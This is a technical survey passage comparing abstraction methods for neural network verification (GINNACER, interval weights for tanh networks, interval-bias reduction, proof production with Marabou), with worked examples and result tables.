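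tᵢ ≤ ReLU(zᵢ) ≤ tᵢ + ReLU(r_D).

The whole group now shares one ReLU. The method allows a group only if r_D ≤ 0 at the center, which makes both bounds equal tᵢ there. A group with a single neuron always meets this condition, so at least one valid partition always exists.

The next layer receives an interval for every neuron and combines the lower and upper ends according to the signs of its weights, as in box propagation. If the intervals entering a layer contain the original values, the intervals leaving it do too, so the abstraction is sound. At the center, the intervals entering the first layer have zero width, so the intervals leaving it and every later layer also have zero width.

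Inputs can be negative, so Manino and colleagues replace each input x with the two values ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose difference is x. This adds 10 ReLUs to an ACAS Xu network and 1,568 to a network with 28 × 28-pixel image inputs. If the inputs have known limits, the user can rescale them to be non-negative instead, or leave the first layer unmerged.

In the earlier example with two biases, the four hidden values are x, x, ReLU(3x − 1) and ReLU(3x − 1), and the outgoing weights are 1, 1, −1 and −1. With x = 1 as the center, all four neurons are active, so the rᵢ are −x, −x, 1 − 3x and 1 − 3x. Their largest weight is −1 and their largest bias is 1, which gives r_D = 1 − x. This is 0 at the center, so all four neurons may share one ReLU.

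| Input x | Original output | Interval weights, one group | GINNACER, one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | −4 to 4 | −2/3 to 2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −6 to 6 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −12 to 12 | −2 |

At x = 1/2, for example, the shared ReLU and every tᵢ equal 1/2, so each hidden neuron gets the interval [1/2, 1]. The output then lies between 2·1/2 − 2·1 = −1 and 2·1 − 2·1/2 = 1. The interval-weight network is more precise only at x = 0, where its merged neuron has to be inactive.

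GINNACER's upper bound of 4 at x = 0 is higher than it needs to be. The lower bound for the last two hidden neurons is 3·0 − 1 = −1, although a ReLU neuron's output can't be negative. Raising these lower bounds to 0 reduces the output's upper bound to 2. The published algorithm omits this correction. The correction adds almost no computation when a program computes bounds for a single input, but an exact solver would need an extra ReLU for every corrected neuron.

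The published algorithm also treats the output layer like a hidden layer and applies a ReLU to it, although Manino and colleagues define their networks without one there. If the original output at the center is −4, the algorithm as printed returns the interval [0, 0]. Passing the last hidden intervals through the output weights without applying a ReLU, as in the table, corrects this.

The bounds are usually exact beyond the center too. If r_D is negative at the center for every group, it stays negative for all sufficiently close inputs, and the bounds remain exact. In the example, they are exact for every x ≥ 1. However, no neuron switches between active and inactive while all the shared ReLUs are 0, so the original network is linear throughout this region. The bounds will therefore lose some precision when a query's input set covers many linear pieces. Because each abstraction is sound everywhere,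 a user can build several with different centers and keep the tightest bounds for each input.

### What GINNACER saves

GINNACER reduces the number of ReLUs but not the number of neurons. Each original neuron keeps its own lower and upper bounds, and each neuron that is active at the center also keeps its original incoming weights.

For two neighboring layers of 50 neurons, eight shared ReLUs have 400 incoming weights. If all 50 target neurons are active at the center, their linear parts need another 2,500 weights. The total of 2,900 is more than the original network has between these layers. The interval-weight network with eight groups in each layer needs 128 interval endpoints.

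This affects the earlier comparison, in which GINNACER was several orders of magnitude more precise than interval weights. GINNACER had as many ReLUs per layer as the interval-weight network had neurons, but it passed far more information from layer to layer. The result is relevant to exact solvers, whose running time depends heavily on the number of ReLUs, but the two abstractions didn't have the same number of weights.

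FastLin, whose linear bounds hold only near a chosen input, was a stronger competitor. GINNACER's bounds were about as tight as FastLin's overall and tighter close to the center. On the larger layers of the network that detects people, FastLin was more precise at large distances. FastLin had an advantage in this test because its bounds were recomputed for each distance, while one GINNACER abstraction was used for all distances.

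Requiring exactness limits how many ReLUs the method can remove. In a small demonstration with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, 9 ReLUs remained in the first layer and 55 in the second. The share of ReLUs removed varied widely between networks, layers and centers. The program merges any valid pair it finds instead of looking for the best one, so a better search might remove more ReLUs.

GINNACER's weights are single numbers, and its bounds are the outputs of a ReLU network, so an exact solver for ordinary ReLU networks could analyze them. Manino and colleagues did not use GINNACER to verify any safety properties. Their method works only for ReLU activations because it relies on an identity specific to ReLU.

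### Interval weights for tanh networks

*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) describes two interval-weight methods that cover odd, monotone activation functions such as tanh. One appears in *Interval Weight-Based Abstraction for Neural Network Verification* (Boudardara, Boussif and colleagues, 2022). The other is INNAbstract, which the same four researchers published in 2023.

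A function σ is odd if σ(−z) = −σ(z). This property offers a way around the sign problem that makes the original merging rule unsound for tanh. Suppose two tanh neurons with sums a and b have outgoing weights 2 and −1 to the same target. Their contribution is

2·tanh(a) − tanh(b) = 2·tanh(a) + tanh(−b) = 3·( ⅔·tanh(a) + ⅓·tanh(−b) ).

The expression in parentheses is an average of tanh(a) and tanh(−b), so it equals tanh(c) for some c between a and −b. A single neuron with an outgoing weight of exactly 3 can therefore replace both, as long as its incoming interval allows the sum c. If the two incoming weights are 1 and −2, flipping the sign of the second gives the interval [1, 2]. For an input of 1, the original neurons contribute about 2.49, and the merged neuron contributes the same when its incoming weight is about 1.19.

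This argument never divides by the group's mean, so it works even when the values have opposite signs. But it covers only one target, because the merged neuron has only one value and another target may need different signs or a different average. A sound rule for several targets needs either separate copies of the merged neuron or wider intervals.

Support for more activation functions doesn't by itself make the bounds tight. Ladner and Althoff report that INNAbstract can reduce ACAS Xu networks to 10 neurons in total, but that the output sets then have a radius of up to 10¹⁷, too large to verify the given properties. Each group then contains at least 30 original neurons on average. The bounds are in line with Lal and Prabhakar's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ for groups of about six. *A Sound Abstraction Method Towards Efficient Neural Networks Verification* (Boudardara, Boussif and Ghazel, 2023) continued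 this line of work.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) aimed mainly for precision in *An Abstraction Neural Network Generator for Efficient Formal Verification*. They introduced a distance-based merging operator and a heuristic algorithm that applies it, and they report more precise outputs than other leading methods. Distance is a sensible merging criterion for interval weights if it takes the outgoing weights into account, because similar weights have a narrow hull.

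### Moving the error into the biases

Ladner and Althoff avoid interval weights altogether. Their method starts from one set of inputs and computes an interval for the value of each neuron in a layer. It then removes the neurons whose intervals are narrow and accounts for them in the next layer's biases:

1. Delete the chosen neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing edges.
2. Leave the weights and biases of the remaining neurons in the layer unchanged.
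3. For each neuron t in the next layer, add the sum of w(s,t)·[lₛ, uₛ] over all deleted neurons s to the bias. Here, w(s,t) is the original weight and [lₛ, uₛ] is the interval for the value of s.

For every allowed input, each deleted neuron's value lies inside its interval, so its true contribution lies inside the interval that replaces it. The reduced network can therefore produce every output that the original produces on this input set. The argument holds for any activation function whose values the program can bound, including ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and Leaky ReLU, with no condition on signs.

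The reduced network is also valid for any subset of the original input set, so a branch-and-bound verifier, which repeatedly divides a query into smaller ones, can build it once and use it for every part. However, recomputing the intervals for a smaller part would make them narrower.

Ladner and Althoff use merge buckets to choose which neurons to merge. A bucket with center y and tolerance δ contains all neurons whose whole interval lies between y − δ and y + δ. Static buckets are centered where the activation function levels off, such as at 0 and 1 for sigmoid. For ReLU, the only static bucket is at 0, and with δ = 0 it removes exactly the neurons that are inactive for the entire input set, which causes no error. Dynamic buckets can be centered on any neuron's interval, but the method uses them only if they contain several neurons.

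This last restriction seems unnecessary. The error from deleting a neuron depends on the width of its interval and on its outgoing weights, not on whether another neuron has similar values. Deleting a neuron with interval [2.99, 3.01] and an outgoing weight of 1 widens the next bias by 0.02, even if no other neuron is close to 3. Ladner and Althoff's formula for several buckets gives the same total error however the deleted neurons are divided among them. A rule based on interval width times outgoing weight could delete isolated neurons too, and would avoid deleting those with large effects on the next layer.

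If the neuron intervals come from box propagation, then box propagation gives the same output range for the reduced network as for the original, because each deleted neuron adds to the next bias exactly what box propagation would have added for it. A more precise analysis may still lose precision, because a deleted neuron's value no longer depends on the input.

### Two merged neurons under both rules

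An example network has one input x, two hidden ReLU neurons, and one output without ReLU. The incoming weights are 1 and 2, the outgoing weights are 3 and −1, and there are no biases. For non-negative x, the output is 3x − 2x = x. The query covers inputs from 1 to 1.1, so the true output range is also 1 to 1.1.

With interval weights, the merged neuron has an incoming weight of [1, 2] and an outgoing weight of 2·[−1, 3] = [−2, 6]. Its value lies between 1 and 2.2, so the output can be anything from −2·2.2 = −4.4 to 6·2.2 = 13.2.

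With interval biases, the hidden neurons have the value intervals [1, 1.1] and [2, 2.2]. Deleting both gives the output the bias

3·[1, 1.1] − [2, 2.2] = [3 − 2.2, 3.3 − 2] = [0.8, 1.3].

| | Interval weights | Interval biases |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons left | 1 | 0 |
| Output range for x from 1 to 1.1 | −4.4 to 13.2 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Output range at x = 5 (true output: 5) | −20 to 60 | 0.8 to 1.3, not valid |
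| Range after rebuilding for x from 0 to 10 | −40 to 120 | −20 to 30 |

For the query, the interval-bias range has a width of 0.5 instead of 17.6. But the interval-bias network always outputs a value between 0.8 and 1.3, which excludes the true output at x = 5. The interval-weight network remains valid there without changes.

Interval weights can also be more precise than interval biases. Suppose three hidden neurons all have the value x, for x from 0 to 1, and their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −2. The original output is always 0. Merging the first two neurons with interval weights gives an outgoing weight of exactly 2, so the output is still 2x − 2x = 0. Deleting them instead replaces their contribution with a bias of [0, 2] that doesn't depend on x, so the output becomes [0, 2] − 2x, which can be anything from −2 to 2. Interval weights are therefore suited to neurons that vary a lot but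 behave alike, and interval biases to neurons that barely vary.

### How far interval biases shrink a network

Ladner and Althoff tested their reduction mainly on image classifiers, with the goal of proving that no small change to the pixels changes the predicted class. Their results for two digit classifiers with six layers of 200 neurons show how the tolerance δ affects size and precision. In these tests, pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and each could change by up to 0.005.

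| Tolerance δ | Sigmoid: neurons left | Sigmoid: images verified | ReLU: neurons left | ReLU: images verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 42% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

The percentages of verified images are relative to the number the same verifier could handle on the original network. The tolerance hardly changes the size of the ReLU network because most of its deleted neurons are inactive for the whole input set. The allowed change to the pixels has a larger effect, and reducing it to 0.001 lowers the share of neurons left in the ReLU network to about 29%.

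The reduction kept only 5% to 15% of the neurons in three other digit networks, which had two to six layers of 256 neurons, and verification still succeeded on all 100 test images. Ladner and Althoff note that DeepAbstract keeps 80% to 90% of the neurons when it has to provide formal error bounds.

The reduction was less effective for ACAS Xu. In one example, 61% of the neurons remained, and verification time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds, including the time to build the reduced network. The ACAS Xu input sets cover wide ranges of distances, angles and speeds, so fewer neurons probably stay nearly constant. The reduced network was still precise enough to verify the property, unlike the far smaller interval-weight abstractions of these networks.

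In convolutional networks, similarity also comes from neighboring pixels, which often have nearly the same color. On one set of convolutional image classifiers, about 10% of the neurons remained on average. For a convolutional digit network, Ladner and Althoff also compressed the input. This left an average of 28 of the 784 input neurons and cut the verification time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

The user doesn't have to choose the tolerance δ. The program starts with a target of very few remaining neurons and finds a matching δ by binary search. If the result is too imprecise to prove the property, the program raises the target and tries again, if necessary until it reaches the original network.

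A reduced network can sometimes be reused for several steps of a control loop. In a test on a quadrotor's neural-network controller, Ladner and Althoff took the set of states the aircraft could be in after four seconds, enlarged it by a factor of 1.5, and reduced the controller for this larger set. The reduced controller was valid for 60% of the remaining evaluations. Whenever the states left the enlarged set, the program switched to the original controller, and each time it could return to the reduced one after one step.

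### Proving the abstraction and the property separately

A "safe" verdict is only as reliable as the program that produced it. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac, Katz, Ladner and Wu describe how a verifier that uses interval-bias reduction could produce a proof for an independent program to check. One part of the proof shows that a "safe" verdict on the abstract network carries over to the original, and the other shows that the abstract network is safe. Because the two parts are independent, the framework can combine different abstraction methods with different verifiers.

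To check that the abstraction is sound, the checker needs the original network, the input set, the forbidden outputs and the final abstract network. It can reconstruct the intermediate networks itself, one layer at a time. For each layer, it has to confirm that

- the remaining neurons have their original weights and biases;
- the intervals for the deleted neurons contain every value these neurons can take on the input set;
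- the intervals added to the next layer's biases equal the deleted neurons' outgoing weights times their value intervals.

This takes little more than one pass of interval arithmetic through the network. The checker doesn't need to be fast, so it could use exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors.

The verifier Marabou, which can already produce proofs for ordinary networks, produces the proof about the abstract network. Its proofs are trees of case splits that can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elboher and colleagues expect abstraction to make them considerably smaller. To avoid wasted work, their algorithm first runs the verifier without producing proofs, and produces one only after it has found a precise enough abstraction.

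Marabou requires single-number weights but can handle interval biases in two ways. The first replaces the equation for a neuron's sum with two inequalities, one for each end of the bias interval. The second adds an input for each interval bias, limits it to that interval, and connects it directly to the neuron with weight 1. The second way also makes interval-bias networks compatible with most other verifiers.

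An error in the paper's example shows why the check is worthwhile. Three deleted neurons have the value intervals [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −5, so the output's bias becomes [−0.55, −0.45]. The two remaining neurons have the intervals [0.18, 0.22] and [1.4, 2] and outgoing weights of −5 and 1. Together they contribute between 0.3 and 1.1, so the output range is −0.25 to 0.65. The paper instead gives −0.05 to 0.45, and uses this incorrect output range as the bias interval in its Marabou query.

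With that bias, the abstract output would be at least 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. But the original network outputs 0.2 when all four inputs are 1, which is allowed. The query is whether the output can be negative, so a verifier would return "no" using an abstraction that excludes a real output. A checker would reject this proof because the bias interval doesn't match the deleted neurons.

Elboher and colleagues present the framework as work in progress. They had not yet implemented it or measured how large the proofs are or how long they take to produce and check.

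The same division would work for interval weights. A program could check the abstraction by confirming only that each merged interval contains the group size times every original weight between the two groups, and that each bias interval contains the original biases. The check doesn't depend on the input set, so one proof of soundness could serve every query about a ReLU network. Marabou could also handle the interval weights with its inequalities, using the same linear bounds on each neuron's sum as the MILP encoding, with the correction for negative inputs.

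### The constructions side by side

The table includes the single-weight method of *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* for comparison.

| Construction | Valid for | Where the intervals are | Solver needed | Activation functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval weights (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal) | all inputs | weights and biases | one that accepts interval weights, such as the MILP encoding with a correction for negative inputs | continuous, without outputs of both signs |
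| GINNACER (Manino and colleagues) | all inputs, and exact at the center | neuron values | interval arithmetic for single inputs, an ordinary ReLU verifier for sets | ReLU |
| Interval biases (Ladner and Althoff) | one input set and its subsets | biases | an ordinary verifier, with extra inputs or inequalities for the biases | any that apply to each neuron separately |
| Single weights, from maximums and sums | all non-negative inputs, upper bounds only | none | an ordinary verifier | ReLU |
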